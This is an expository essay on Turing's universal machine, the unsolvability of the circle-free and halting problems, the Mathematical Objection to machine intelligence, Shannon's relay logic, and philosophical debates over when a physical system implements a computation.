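It is hard to say how many people the universal machine surprised in 1936. Copeland and Sommaruga (2015), in *The Stored-Program Universal Computer*, call the idea revolutionary at a time when engineers built different machines for different purposes, and think it now seems obvious only because nearly everyone owns a universal machine. Haigh and Priestley found little sign that early readers noticed it. Church's review treated the paper as a contribution to the decision problem and left the universal machine out. Haigh and Priestley know of nobody who retold the idea before von Neumann, and as late as 1958 Martin Davis told readers of his textbook that they could skip the page about it. Readers interested in the decision problem could reasonably ignore the universal machine, since Turing described it in more detail than his proof required. Post had found something similar in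 the 1920s but had not published it. So the idea probably seemed revolutionary mainly to people who already had computers in mind.

### Programmable, general-purpose, stored-program and universal

People often use these four words as if they meant the same thing, but each describes a different property.

A machine is programmable if its operators can change its sequence of operations without rebuilding it. The operators of Colossus, the electronic codebreaking machine that began work at Bletchley Park in Britain in 1944, did this by setting switches and rerouting cables. According to Copeland and Sommaruga, however, Colossus was not general-purpose, because its designer had built it for codebreaking.

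"General-purpose" means that a machine can handle a wide range of problems. The usual example is ENIAC, an electronic computer that first ran at the University of Pennsylvania in 1945. It could work on very different problems, though setting it up for a new one could take up to three weeks. The term is not defined exactly enough to settle every case, as *Reconsidering the Stored-Program Concept* (Haigh, Priestley and Rope, 2014) illustrates with a dispute from the 1980s. Arthur Burks, who had worked on ENIAC, and Alice Burks tried to specify what a general-purpose computer must be able to do. The historian Brian Randell answered that ENIAC did not qualify, because it could not use its results so far to choose among items in its rewritable memory.

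A stored-program computer holds its instructions in the same fast memory as its data. The Manchester Baby, which ran its first program on 21 June 1948, was one, although it had only 32 words of memory and no instruction for adding. The much larger Harvard Mark I instead read its instructions from punched paper tape, so to repeat a group of instructions its operators either punched the group many times or glued the ends of the tape together to make a loop. A stored-program computer can repeat instructions by going back to the same place in memory.

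A universal machine can compute whatever any Turing machine can, given the right description and enough memory. Turing's 1936 machine is the standard example. Universality concerns what a machine can compute, while a stored-program computer is defined by where it keeps its instructions, so neither property guarantees the other. A computer that fetched its instructions from memory but could only add numbers and stop would be a stored-program computer, but it could not imitate even the machine that prints 0101... forever. Conversely, the definition of universality does not require a machine to keep its instructions together with its data.

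Haigh, Priestley and Rope trace some of the confusion to the history of the term "stored program". The earliest use they found was at IBM in 1949, where engineers needed to distinguish a program in electronic memory from one of up to 60 instructions wired on a plugboard. Historians took up the term in the 1970s to separate modern computers from earlier ones, and some later writers merged it with Turing's universality. When the historian Doron Swade asked computer historians and pioneers why the stored program mattered, they all agreed that it did but each gave a different reason.

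Copeland and Sommaruga argue that the stored-program concept originated in the 1936 universal machine, because the description of the imitated machine is on the same tape as the working, and in the same code. This does make the universal machine a stored-program machine in the logical sense, but it lacks two features that were important in the computers of the 1940s.

The universal machine doesn't change its instructions during a calculation. It erases only its temporary marks, which are never on the squares that hold the description of the machine it is imitating, and it can't change its own table. In the 1945 design for EDVAC, ENIAC's planned successor, a program could end a loop or move to the next number in a list only by altering part of one of its own instructions. The University of Manchester's *Stored-program Computers* calls the technique a necessity on such primitive hardware and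 says programmers rarely use it today. It adds convenience but doesn't enlarge the range of computable functions, because a machine that alters its instructions is still following a finite table, which the universal machine can imitate.

The other missing feature is addressed memory, in which every location has a number and the machine can go directly to a location by giving its number. The universal machine has to move along the tape until it finds the right mark, so the time needed to reach a digit grows in proportion to the amount stored. In a draft for a 1945 report on the computer he was designing, Turing called this the essential reason he could not use the 1936 arrangement in a practical machine. With addresses, about log₂ *N* binary digits are enough to specify one of *N* places, so 20 can pick out one digit among a million.

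### "Many tasks" and "every task"

"Universal machine" can be taken to mean two different things. The first is that a single machine can do many tasks, which people could see without a definition of computation. Jacquard's loom wove different patterns from different sets of punched cards, and anyone could check this by changing the cards. An engineer with a list of ten calculating machines could try to build one that did the work of all ten, and test it against each.

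The other idea is that a single machine can do every task that any machine can do. Demonstrations could not establish this, because the claim covers machines that nobody has designed yet. It also has no exact meaning until someone says what counts as a machine, and the claim that no method solves the decision problem raises the same difficulty.

Turing's definition supplied that meaning and was also essential to the construction. Every machine has a finite table, and every line of every table has the same five parts, so one code can describe all the machines and one procedure can follow the descriptions. If a machine could have infinitely many states, with no pattern in what it did in each, there would be no finite description for the universal machine to read. A different definition could have served the same purpose. Post's "complete normal system" contained all other normal systems, and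 he could say so precisely because he had defined a normal system.

Turing's theorem is only about Turing machines. Von Neumann went further in a 1949 lecture and said that one suitably designed machine can do "anything that can be done by automata at all". If automata are devices that follow finite tables, his claim is Turing's theorem. If they include people calculating by rule, it also depends on the Church–Turing thesis. If they include every possible physical device, it depends on the physical Church–Turing thesis.

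Someone trying to build a machine that does as many tasks as possible might build a universal one without anyone knowing it. But as Copeland and Sommaruga point out, nobody could judge whether the designs of Babbage or the German engineer Konrad Zuse were universal until Turing had defined the term.

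## What no machine can compute

The universal machine imitates any machine whose description is on its tape, including one that gets stuck. Turing called a machine circle-free if it prints infinitely many 0s and 1s, and circular if it prints only finitely many. The machine that prints 0101... is circle-free. A machine that computes one whole number and then prints nothing more is circular, and so is one that runs forever but writes only rough notes in other symbols.

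The names can mislead, because a circular machine need not repeat itself. *Did Turing Prove the Undecidability of the Halting Problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) describes a program that searches for twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. It prints a digit each time it finds another pair. If there are infinitely many pairs, the program is circle-free. If there is a last pair, the program is circular, though it keeps searching forever without repeating itself. In 2024, nobody knew which was true. A general test for circle-freeness would have settled this question and many others by calculation alone, but Turing proved that no machine can carry out such a test.

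### Turing's diagonal argument

Suppose that a machine, D, could test any description number. After finitely many steps it would print "s", for satisfactory, if the number described a circle-free machine, and "u" if it did not. By going through the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on and keeping those that D marked "s", one could list all the circle-free machines in order. Suppose the list began like this:

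| Place on the list | Digits the machine prints |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | **0** 1 0 1 ... |
| 2 | 0 **0** 1 0 ... |
| 3 | 1 1 **1** 1 ... |

The first digit of the first sequence, the second digit of the second, and so on down the diagonal, form the sequence 001... Swapping every 0 and 1 gives 110... This new sequence differs from the first on the list in its first digit, from the second in its second digit, and so on, so it is not on the list. But if D existed, a machine could use D to compute it. To find the *n*th digit, the machine would imitate the *n*th machine on the list until that machine had printed *n* digits, and then print the opposite of the last one. It would do this forever, so it would be circle-free, and its sequence would have to be on the list. This is a contradiction, so D cannot exist.

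Turing thought this proof perfectly sound, but feared that it might leave readers with a feeling that "there must be something wrong". The instructions for finding each digit look complete, and the proof does not show where a machine following them would fail. He therefore gave a different proof, about a machine that he called H, which copies the digits on the diagonal without swapping them. H works as follows:

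1. It takes the whole numbers in turn and uses D to test each one.
2. If D prints "u", H goes on to the next number.
3. If D prints "s", H adds one to its count of satisfactory numbers. If the count is now *r*, H imitates the machine with that description number until it has printed *r* digits, and prints the last of these as its own next digit.

H must be circle-free. It takes only finitely many steps on each number, because D always gives an answer and a circle-free machine always reaches its *r*th digit. H also never runs out of satisfactory numbers, because adding an unused line to a machine's table gives the same machine a new description number.

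H has a finite table, so it too has a description number, K. Since H is circle-free, D must print "s" for K. Suppose seven smaller numbers were satisfactory, so K is the eighth. H must now find the eighth digit printed by the machine K describes, which is H itself. It starts imitating its own work from the beginning. The imitation produces the same seven digits, reaches K, and has to start another imitation to find the eighth. That one does the same, and so on without end. The eighth digit never appears, so H is circular after all.

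The impossible part of H's work must therefore be D's test. As the philosopher Jack Copeland explains in his edition of Turing's papers, the universal machine can do everything else that H requires, such as reading descriptions and imitating the machines they describe.

The theorem rules out a single machine that is right about every description number, but it does not rule out deciding particular cases. The 0101... machine is clearly circle-free, and for any finite set of numbers there is a machine that prints the right verdicts, because its table could contain them. Turing wrote that it might be possible to calculate as many verdicts as one liked, but not by a uniform process. After enough of them, "an essentially new method is necessary" to get more.

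### Halting and printing

The best-known unsolvable problem today is the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop. The usual proof is by contradiction. Suppose a program could always determine whether another program would stop when given its own text as input. One could then write a program, *q*, that runs this test on whatever text it receives, then runs forever if the result is "stops" and stops if the result is "runs forever". Given its own text, *q* would stop exactly if it did not stop, which is impossible, so no program can perform this test in every case.

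Turing's 1936 paper does not contain the word "halt", and its machines are not supposed to stop. Yet Hamkins and Nenu quote eleven passages, including one by Hamkins, that credit the paper with proving the halting problem undecidable. Stephen Kleene published the argument in a textbook in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in print in 1958.

Turing's problem of deciding whether a machine is circle-free is also harder than the halting problem. If a program stops, someone who watches it for long enough will see it stop. Watching can never confirm that a machine will print infinitely many digits, and it usually can't confirm that a machine has printed its last one. Even a machine given the correct answer to every halting question could not always determine whether another machine is circle-free. A harder problem is easier to prove unsolvable, so Turing's theorem about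 circle-free machines is weaker than the halting theorem.

Turing then considered whether a machine could tell if any given machine will ever print a 0, a problem equivalent to the halting problem. Suppose that a machine, E, could always do this. For any machine M, let M1 be the same machine except that it replaces the first 0 with another mark. M2 replaces the first two 0s, and so on. Another machine, G, uses E to test M, M1, M2 and so on in turn, and prints a 0 whenever it finds one that never prints a 0. If M prints only three 0s, M3 prints none, so G prints a 0. If M prints 0s forever, so does every other machine in the series, and G never prints a 0. Testing G with E would therefore show whether M prints infinitely many 0s. The same method works for 1s, and a machine is circle-free if it prints infinitely many of either. E could therefore be used to tell whether any machine is circle-free,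 as D was supposed to do, and no machine can do that.

### From machines to logic

To connect his machines to the decision problem, Turing translated their behaviour into first-order logic. He used relation symbols with meanings such as "at stage *x*, square *y* bears a 0" and "at stage *x*, the machine is in state b". Each line of a machine table becomes a statement in this logic. The first line of the 0101... machine becomes the statement that if at some stage the machine is in state b and scanning a blank square, then at the next stage that square bears a 0, the machine is in state c and scanning the square to the right, and the other squares are unchanged.

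For each machine M, Turing combined these statements into a formula that means "if M starts on a blank tape and follows its table, then at some stage a 0 appears." If M does print a 0, the formula is provable, because one can write out M's steps up to that point as a proof. Conversely, a provable formula is true whatever its symbols stand for, so if this formula is provable, it is true of M, and M prints a 0. A machine that could determine which formulas are provable could therefore also determine which machines ever print a 0, which no machine can do.

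Strictly, this proves only that no Turing machine solves the decision problem. Concluding that no effective method solves it also requires the Church–Turing thesis. Turing acknowledged that his statements about a "general process" depended on his definition of computability. Church's earlier proof needed the same kind of assumption.

Unsolvable problems later turned up outside logic. One was Hilbert's 1900 problem about whole-number solutions of polynomial equations. Cooper (2012), in *The Incomputable Alan Turing*, credits Davis, Hilary Putnam, Julia Robinson and Yuri Matiyasevich with proving that no method solves it. Cooper takes this as evidence that unsolvable problems arise naturally in everyday arithmetic, not just in examples that logicians construct.

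### What the theorem rules out in real devices

In 1935 an engineer could say that a certain design would not work, or that nobody had built a certain device. Turing's theorem allows the stronger claim that no machine can do a certain task. Suppose a company offers a checker that can tell, for every program and without ever being wrong, whether the program will display a certain error message. This is the printing problem, so a customer can reject the offer without asking who wrote the checker or what hardware it runs on, provided that it follows a finite table. The theorem still allows useful checkers, such as one that is right about most programs, one that is right about every program of some restricted kind, or one that sometimes prints "don't know".

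Unlike Turing's machines, real computers have finite memories. A computer that receives no further input therefore has only finitely many possible conditions, and if it ever returns to an earlier one, it will repeat itself forever. A larger computer could, in principle, find out whether it will stop by running it for long enough. But Turing (1950) put the number of possible conditions of the computer then working at Manchester at about 2^165,000, so nobody could wait for the result. The larger computer also couldn't use this method on computers larger than itself. Since the universal machine can imitate any real computer that follows a table, no such computer can do what the universal machine cannot. The physical Church–Turing thesis concerns whether some other kind of physical device could.

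### The mathematical objection

Perhaps people can do things that no machine can. Post had formulated an argument for this by 1921, and in 1950 Turing named this kind of argument the "Mathematical Objection". The philosopher John Lucas published a famous version in 1961, and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose published others in 1989 and 1994.

Turing's 1950 version concerns a machine, X, that answers yes-or-no questions. One can build a second machine, Y, that contains a copy of X and a description of Y itself. Whatever anyone asks it, Y runs X on the question "Will Y ever answer yes?" and gives the opposite answer. If X answers no, Y answers yes, so X is wrong. If X answers yes, Y always answers no, so X is wrong again. If X never answers, neither does Y, so the correct answer is no and X has failed to give it.

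The objection is that a person can do better:

1. If a person's mathematical ability were that of a machine, there would be some particular machine, X, that matched it.
2. There is a question that X cannot answer correctly.
3. The person can answer that question correctly.
4. So X does not match the person. Since X could be any machine, no machine does.

The reasoning is valid, and Turing's theorem guarantees that there is a question X can't answer correctly. The weak point is the claim that the person can answer it. If X has already answered, this is easy, because the person knows that X's answer is wrong. But if X hasn't answered yet, the person has to know whether it ever will. The usual solution is to assume that X never gives a wrong answer. Then X will never answer, and the correct answer is no. So the person has to know that X makes no mistakes.

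The same is true of the version based on Gödel's theorem, which Lucas used. A person can see that if a formal system is consistent, its Gödel formula G is true, but the system can prove this conditional too, as Putnam pointed out in 1960. The person has an advantage only if they know that the system is consistent. They may well know this about a short list of familiar axioms, but the objection requires them to know it about a machine that matches all of their own mathematical ability. In 1947 Turing guessed that the brain's memory held about ten billion binary digits. Nobody could read a description of that length and be sure that it never leads to a falsehood. People have been wrong about much shorter lists of principles, including the seemingly obvious ones that led to the paradoxes of set theory.

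### Turing's replies

Turing's "short answer" in 1950 was that people had only asserted, "without any sort of proof", that the human intellect has no such limits. He thought the objection deserved a fuller reply, because catching a machine in an error does give people a feeling of superiority. He replied that the person has beaten only that one machine, and that "there would be no question of triumphing simultaneously over all machines". Beating X shows that a person is not X. To show that they are not a machine at all, they would have to beat the machine that matches them, if there is one, and beating simpler machines is no evidence that they could. Another machine could also beat X. Given X's description and the assurance that X makes no mistakes, a simple program can construct the question about Y and answer no.

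Turing had already given a different reply in *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947* (Turing, 1947), a talk to the London Mathematical Society about the computer he was designing. He imagined an opponent who says that a machine built to sort provable formulas from unprovable ones must sometimes fail to answer, while a mathematician would look for new methods and eventually decide. Turing replied, "If a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent." He asked for "fair play" for the machine. Mathematicians make blunders when they try new methods, and other people overlook these and give them another chance. A machine could likewise give an occasional wrong answer instead of none.

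A machine that follows its table perfectly can still make mistakes. In 1950 Turing separated errors of functioning, in which a machine breaks down, from errors of conclusion, in which it works as designed but prints something false. An abstract machine can't break down, but its table could make it print "0 = 1" repeatedly. A more useful machine might draw general conclusions from examples, and these would sometimes be wrong.

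The theorem also applies to machines that are allowed to make mistakes, because X still fails on the question about Y. Allowing mistakes does remove the contrast with people, who fail on questions too. But making mistakes is not in itself a sign of intelligence. In a radio talk of about 1951, Turing pointed out that a machine that printed every possible statement would eventually print all the true ones, and would be worthless. An intelligent machine would have to print true statements more often than false ones, and he doubted that anyone could make this requirement exact.

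Nobody has shown that even an ideal mathematician, who made no mistakes, could settle every question. A defender of the objection could argue that machines should be compared with this ideal, because human mistakes are only slips that mathematicians find and correct, but the argument would rely on the same unproved assumption that Turing complained about in 1950.

Copeland suggests that Turing's full answer was that machines can learn. If a teacher gives a machine a better method whenever it goes wrong, its description changes, and it becomes a different Turing machine that can prove more. This seems right for a machine that keeps getting new ideas from outside. But if a fixed rule governs all the changes and nothing comes in from outside, the machine and all its future versions amount to one Turing machine, and the theorem applies to it. Turing observed in 1947 that human mathematicians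 have long training and that no one adds very much to the body of knowledge, so it would be unfair to expect a machine to do everything on its own.

### The debate since Turing

Lucas concluded that no scientific enquiry could ever exhaust the human mind. Penrose apparently thinks physics can explain the mind, though not as a computation. Copeland argues that the objection, if it worked, would rule out much more than computation. In 1938 Turing described oracle machines, which can obtain answers to some questions that no Turing machine can answer. These machines have unsolvable problems of their own, so the same argument would show that the mind is not an oracle machine either. Penrose accepts that the argument applies this widely. That leaves it unclear what scientific account of the mind he could accept, and makes it more likely that the argument contains a mistake.

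Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, argues that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that some part of human thinking is not computable, and that no such argument has won the general acceptance that the halting problem proof has. He wrote the piece as the "yes" side of a planned debate book, but he concludes only that there is no known logical or mathematical reason why AI should fail, which does not show that it will succeed.

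The mathematical objection is about questions that a given machine can never answer correctly, however long it runs. The AI proofs of famous open problems in 2026 do not test this objection directly, because the theorems were provable. A machine that went through all possible proofs, like the one Turing described in 1936, would have found them eventually.

The objection's supporters often assume, as Turing's opponent did in 1947, that only people can find new methods. The proofs do count against this assumption, because a famous problem that stays open has usually resisted the known methods, so solving it often takes a new one. The limits also need not matter much in practice. An AI system that publishes only proofs accepted by a checking program must leave some questions unanswered, but these need not be ones that mathematicians care about.

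### Whether anyone needed these limits

A person could think that a machine might be intelligent, and that it would make mistakes, without knowing what machines can't compute. In a 1945 design report, Turing wrote that a computer might "display intelligence at the risk of its making occasional serious mistakes", and gave chess as an example. Copeland thinks Turing probably had in mind searches guided by rules of thumb, which find answers quickly but sometimes miss them. Turing knew such searches well from his wartime work on the bombe, a codebreaking machine. Someone with that experience could have had the same idea without a theorem about what machines can't compute.

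Turing's theory was used to answer the mathematical objection, but it was also needed to state the objection precisely. Gödel's theorem is about formal systems, and Turing noted in 1950 that using it against machines requires a way to describe formal systems as machines and machines as formal systems. Post could make the argument in 1921 only because he had developed his own theory.

The unsolvability of the decision problem showed that a machine doing mathematics would have to search for proofs, as people do, with no guarantee of finding one. Someone with only the mathematics of 1935 could reasonably have shared Behmann's hope of settling every mathematical question mechanically, and taken this as the goal of machine intelligence. Failed attempts alone, however many, would not have proved them wrong.

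## When a physical machine computes a function

Turing's theorems are about machine tables, which are mathematical objects and, unlike physical machines, can't wear out or run out of tape. Applying the theorems to a physical object requires knowing when that object counts as carrying out a table. Philosophers use the term "implementation" for this relation between a physical system and an abstract computation.

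The usual definition starts from a mapping, a rule that assigns abstract states to physical ones. In a mechanical adding machine, for example, the mapping might assign the digit 7 to a wheel that has made seven tenths of a turn. The object implements the table if, whenever it is in a physical state mapped to A and the table takes A to B, its physical state one step later is mapped to B. If *m* is the mapping, *F* takes each physical state to the next one, and *T* takes each abstract state to the next one, the condition is *m*(*F*(*s*)) = *T*(*m*(*s*)) for every physical state *s* that the mapping covers. Running the machine for a step and then reading it must give the same result as reading it and then looking up the next state in the table.

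To compute a function, a machine also needs inputs and outputs. According to Copeland, in *The Broad Conception of Computation*, someone must be able to arrange part of the machine to represent the input, and the machine's own activity must arrange some part of it to represent the output. The machine also needs some basic operations and a way of ordering them, including feeding the result of one into another.

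### Turing's wheel and lamp

Turing used the term "discrete-state machine" for a machine that moves by sudden jumps between clearly distinct states. The example in Turing (1950) is a wheel that clicks round a third of a turn every second unless a lever holds it still. A lamp lights in one of the wheel's three positions, which Turing called q1, q2 and q3. His description of the machine fits into one table:

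| | Wheel in q1 | Wheel in q2 | Wheel in q3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Next position if the lever is off | q2 | q3 | q1 |
| Next position if the lever is on | q1 | q2 | q3 |
| Lamp | off | off | on |

If the wheel starts in q1 and nobody touches the lever, the lamp is on after 2 seconds, after 5, after 8 and so on. The machine therefore computes the function whose value is 1 if dividing the number of seconds by 3 leaves a remainder of 2, and 0 otherwise. If someone uses the lever, the machine counts only the seconds when the lever is off.

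Turing conceded that strictly there are no discrete-state machines, because everything moves continuously. A real wheel passes through every angle between q1 and q2. The mapping can handle this by assigning q1 to a range of angles, say up to ten degrees either side of the resting place, and assigning no state to the angles between ranges. One then reads the wheel once a second, after it has settled. Turing compared this to treating a light switch as definitely on or off, which he called "a convenient fiction".

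The ranges also keep small errors from growing. If the wheel has a notch at each resting place and stops two degrees short, it will slip into the notch, and the next click will start from the right place. Turing contrasted this with the universe as a whole, in which moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. According to *Alan Turing: the logical and physical basis of computing* (Hodges, 2007), Turing explained in 1947 that each discrete state corresponds to a region of a physical system's possible configurations, and that an unusually large fluctuation in the system's heat could still push it into the wrong region. In 1948 he estimated that such an error would be virtually certain only after 10^(10^17) years.

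The table can be implemented without a wheel. A person could do it with a coin and three saucers, moving the coin to the next saucer every second unless a friend raises a hand, and calling out "on" whenever the coin is in the third saucer. Two electrical relays could also implement it, with three of their four combined settings mapped to the table's states. A physicist would need different equations for the wheel, the coin and the relays, but anyone with the table can predict the lamp, the call or the current.

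### Adding two digits with relays

A more useful example is the addition of two binary digits. The answer can be as large as 2, which is 10 in binary, so it needs two digits, a carry digit and a sum digit.

| First digit | Second digit | Carry digit | Sum digit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Claude Shannon, a 21-year-old student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, designed an adder from switches and relays (switches that an electromagnet opens and closes) in his master's thesis, *A Symbolic Analysis of Relay and Switching Circuits* (1937). He let 0 stand for a closed circuit and 1 for an open one, because he thought of the number as the obstruction to the current.

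The carry circuit consists of two switches side by side, A for one digit and B for the other. Current gets through if either is closed, so the circuit is open, and the carry digit is 1, only when both digits are 1. Shannon's equation for the sum digit describes a circuit in which current has to get through two pairs of contacts, with the contacts in each pair side by side. One pair has a contact that moves with A and one that does the opposite of B, and the other has a contact that does the opposite of A and one that moves with B.

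To add 1 and 0, a person opens A and closes B. The contact that moves with A and the one that moves opposite to B are both open, so no current gets through that pair. The circuit is therefore open, and the sum digit is 1. To add 1 and 1, the person opens both switches. The contacts that move opposite to A and B are now closed, so current gets through both pairs and the sum digit is 0. The carry digit is 1, so the answer is 10.

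For longer numbers, Shannon used a circuit for each column, which adds the column's two digits and the carry from the column to its right. The sum digit is 1 if exactly one or all three of these digits are 1, and the carry digit is 1 if at least two are. For example, 3 and 1 are 11 and 01 in binary. The right-hand column gives 0 and carries 1, the next column does the same, and the final carry becomes the first digit of the answer, 100.

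Copeland describes a very different adder, which stores electric charge. When someone applies two charges to it, it holds their sum. If one unit of charge stands for the number 1, then adding 1 and 1 gives two units, with nothing to carry. This device and Shannon's circuit compute the same function in different ways, so they do not share a table. The wheel and the coin have more in common because they go through the same abstract states in the same order.

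Turing called it a superstition to attach importance, as people often did, to the fact that computers and nervous systems are both electrical. Babbage's Analytical Engine would have been entirely mechanical, and some computers of Turing's day stored their data mainly as sound. Since all digital computers are in a sense equivalent, he concluded, the use of electricity "cannot be of theoretical importance". He recommended looking instead for "mathematical analogies of function" between computers and the nervous system.

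### Logic machines before Turing

People had built the same logical function in several materials long before 1936. George Boole, an English mathematician, published an algebra of logic in the mid-nineteenth century. Its letters can stand for either classes of things or statements, and the same rules of calculation apply to both. Each of the four terms in Jevons's logic piano could be present or absent, giving 16 possible combinations. A premise such as "all iron is metal" rules out the four combinations that include iron but not metal.

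According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other logicians soon did similar work by other means. In 1880 John Venn published the diagrams now named after him and a small machine that let wooden pieces of a diagram drop out of place. He meant the machine as a joke at the expense of Jevons's piano, and a later critic called it only "a more cumbersome diagram". Allan Marquand, a student of Peirce, designed a machine with a lettered plate and sixteen dials that, like the piano, showed which combinations were consistent with the premises. Peirce sketched his electrical switches for "and" and "or" in an 1886 letter suggesting that Marquand make an electrical version. Many years later Church found a detailed relay diagram of Marquand's machine, drawn by an unknown person, among Marquand's papers.

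These logicians could see that a particular logical task did not depend on wood, dials or electricity, and they showed this for each device by building or drawing it. Peirce went much further. In the 1886 letter he wrote that it was "by no means hopeless" to expect an electrical machine for very difficult mathematical problems. Around 1900 he wrote that logic had advanced far enough to make it "a mere question of expense" to build a machine that would grind out all the known theorems of arithmetic. He was roughly right, since a machine can list everything that follows from a set of axioms. But he also searched for a mechanical method of deciding all of first-order logic. He seems never to have doubted that there was one, and he had no theory with which he could have shown that it was impossible.

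Shannon showed that the part of Boole's algebra that deals with statements, in the form it had taken by the 1930s, also describes one kind of machine, a circuit of switches. Each letter stands for a switch, and its value is 0 if the switch is closed and 1 if it is open. Adding X and Y means connecting them one after the other, and multiplying them means connecting them side by side. Of his basic rules, only 1 + 1 = 1 differs from ordinary arithmetic. It holds because two open switches in a row make an open circuit. Since each letter can only be 0 or 1, anyone can prove a law by trying all the cases. The law X + XY = X, for example, has four cases.

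Any theorem about statements then becomes a theorem about circuits. Designers could already build a circuit by what Shannon called a "cut and try" method, but the result was seldom the simplest. With the algebra they could simplify an equation on paper and then draw the circuit. One of Shannon's examples is a relay that must operate when exactly one, three or four of four other relays operate. An ordinary arrangement took 20 contacts, and Shannon reduced it to 14.

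Shannon also calculated that *n* switches allow 2^(2^*n*) functions, so there are 16 for two switches and 256 for three. He gave a method for expanding any of them into an equation, and so into a circuit. He wrote that any operation that someone can completely describe in a finite number of steps, using words such as "if", "or" and "and", "can be done automatically with relays". His references include works by Boole and Whitehead but none by Turing.

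Shannon's statement sounds very like the Church–Turing thesis, but he had not defined the operations it covered, so nobody could have used it to prove that relays could not perform some operation. His theory of circuits could not have revealed such an operation either, because each circuit has a fixed number of switches, and every function of a fixed number of switches has a circuit. Some relay circuit would even correctly determine whether a machine is circle-free for every description number below a million, though nobody knows how to find out which circuit it is. Uncomputable functions appear only when one finite device has to handle inputs of every length. Shannon's adder needs more columns for longer numbers, whereas a Turing machine with a fixed table can add numbers of any length.

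Shannon designed a separate machine for each job. The most ambitious would have printed the smallest factor of every whole number up to 100 million and marked the primes. He estimated that this would take about two months. He noted that J. P. Kulik had spent 20 years making such a table by hand, and that it had too many errors to be worth publishing. An engineer who had read Shannon's thesis could prove things about every circuit of switches and relays. The 1936 theory covers everything that implements a finite table, including machines with no switches. With it, the engineer could also say that one machine can imitate all the others, and that none of them can solve certain problems.

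### Whether a rock computes everything

The definition of implementation seems flawed because it puts no restriction on the mapping. Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary physical system therefore implements every finite table without inputs.

His argument applies to a rock and to Turing's wheel with the lever off. The rock's surroundings are always warming it, cooling it and pulling on it, so its exact physical condition is never the same twice. Suppose that in six seconds the rock goes through conditions r1, r2, r3, r4, r5 and r6, while the wheel goes through q1, q2, q3, q1, q2 and q3. Let the mapping assign q1 to r1 and r4, q2 to r2 and r5, and q3 to r3 and r6. Every change in the rock's condition then matches the table, so by the definition the rock has implemented it. A different mapping would make the same rock implement a different table.

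In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), the philosopher John Searle similarly claimed that some pattern in the movement of molecules in the wall behind him must match the structure of WordStar, a word-processing program. He concluded that computation is something observers read into the physical world, not a feature of it. If so, the fourth claim of the Turing-style understanding is in doubt, because a description of what a machine computes would describe only the observer's choice of mapping, not the machine.

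One weakness in the argument is that the answers come from whoever makes the mapping. Nobody can use the rock to find out whether the lamp will be on after eight seconds, because extending the mapping that far requires already knowing what the wheel does. With the adder, by contrast, a person decides in advance that an open switch means 1, sets the switches and learns the answer from the relays. Copeland objected to Searle's wall on these grounds in 1996.

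David Chalmers, in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), pointed out that the mapping should also hold for what would have happened in other circumstances. If someone had pulled the lever after two seconds, the wheel would have stayed in q3. The rock has no lever, and Putnam's mapping covers only the six conditions the rock actually went through.

But Chalmers found that this requirement alone is too weak. Suppose an object contains something that works as a clock, so that its condition never repeats, and a dial that stays wherever someone sets it. Each dial setting can stand for a different starting state, and the mapping can assign a suitable abstract state to each combination of setting and time. The object then satisfies the stricter definition for every table without inputs. Adding inputs only partly solves the problem, because a device that records all its inputs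 and gives the right outputs can count as implementing any table that gives the same outputs, whatever goes on inside it.

His solution was to require more structure. A state is a list of parts rather than a single label, and the mapping must assign a separate piece of the physical system to each part, with the pieces depending on each other as the table requires. The adder has one switch for each digit and one relay for the carry. When both digits are 1, flipping either switch would change the position of the carry relay. Turing machines have this structure because the symbol on each square of the tape is a separate part of the machine's overall state. Someone who claims that a rock implements the universal machine would have to find a separate piece of rock for every square and show that the pieces affect each other in the right way. An arbitrary list of the rock's total conditions does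 not show this. This seems to me a convincing answer to Putnam.

Searle had argued in advance that a stricter definition would not help, because someone still has to decide what the physical states stand for. Shannon's circuit shows that he had a point. If a closed circuit now stands for 1 and an open one for 0, the carry circuit gives 1 when at least one digit is 1, and the sum circuit gives 1 when the digits are equal. The output is 01 for 0 and 0, 10 for 0 and 1 in either order, and 11 for 1 and 1. In binary these are 1, 2, 2 and 3, so the same relays now compute *a* + *b* + 1. Shannon knew the general principle behind this, that exchanging 0 with 1 and addition with multiplication turns each of his theorems into another theorem.

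Later accounts of implementation deal with this differently. Oron Shagrir argues that what a system computes depends partly on what its states represent. Gualtiero Piccinini's *Physical Computation* (2015) instead requires the system to be a mechanism whose function is to process its states according to a rule, which excludes rocks and walls. The choice between *a* + *b* and *a* + *b* + 1 is a much smaller problem than Putnam's argument, because it leaves a few possible functions rather than all of them, much as the marks "10" can mean ten or two. It also doesn't affect Turing's limits. A Turing machine can swap 0s and 1s, so a change of convention like this never turns a computable function into an uncomputable one.

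### Calculation by people and calculation by physics

The Church–Turing thesis is about human calculation, and the main argument for it is Turing's analysis of how people calculate. The physical Church–Turing thesis is the claim that no physical process can compute a function that a Turing machine cannot. Evidence for one need not be evidence for the other. Newell and others cited the agreement between Turing's, Church's and Post's definitions of computability as a reason to think that no machine can compute more than a Turing machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this is a fallacy, because all these definitions were attempts to capture what people can calculate by following rules.

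Gandy was perhaps the first to separate the two claims explicitly, in 1980. He pointed out that a machine could compute more than a Turing machine can in a world that obeyed Newton's physics, where rods can be rigid at any length and signals can travel at any speed. His theorem therefore assumes a minimum size for a machine's parts and a maximum speed for its signals. It also excludes machines that work with continuous quantities.

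An imaginary machine that speeds up without limit could determine whether any given Turing machine ever stops, which no ordinary Turing machine can do in every case. It takes one second for its first step, half a second for the next, a quarter for the one after that, and so on, so it finishes infinitely many steps in two seconds. It first writes 0 on an answer square and then starts simulating the given machine. If the simulated machine stops, it changes the 0 to 1. After two seconds, the square holds the answer.

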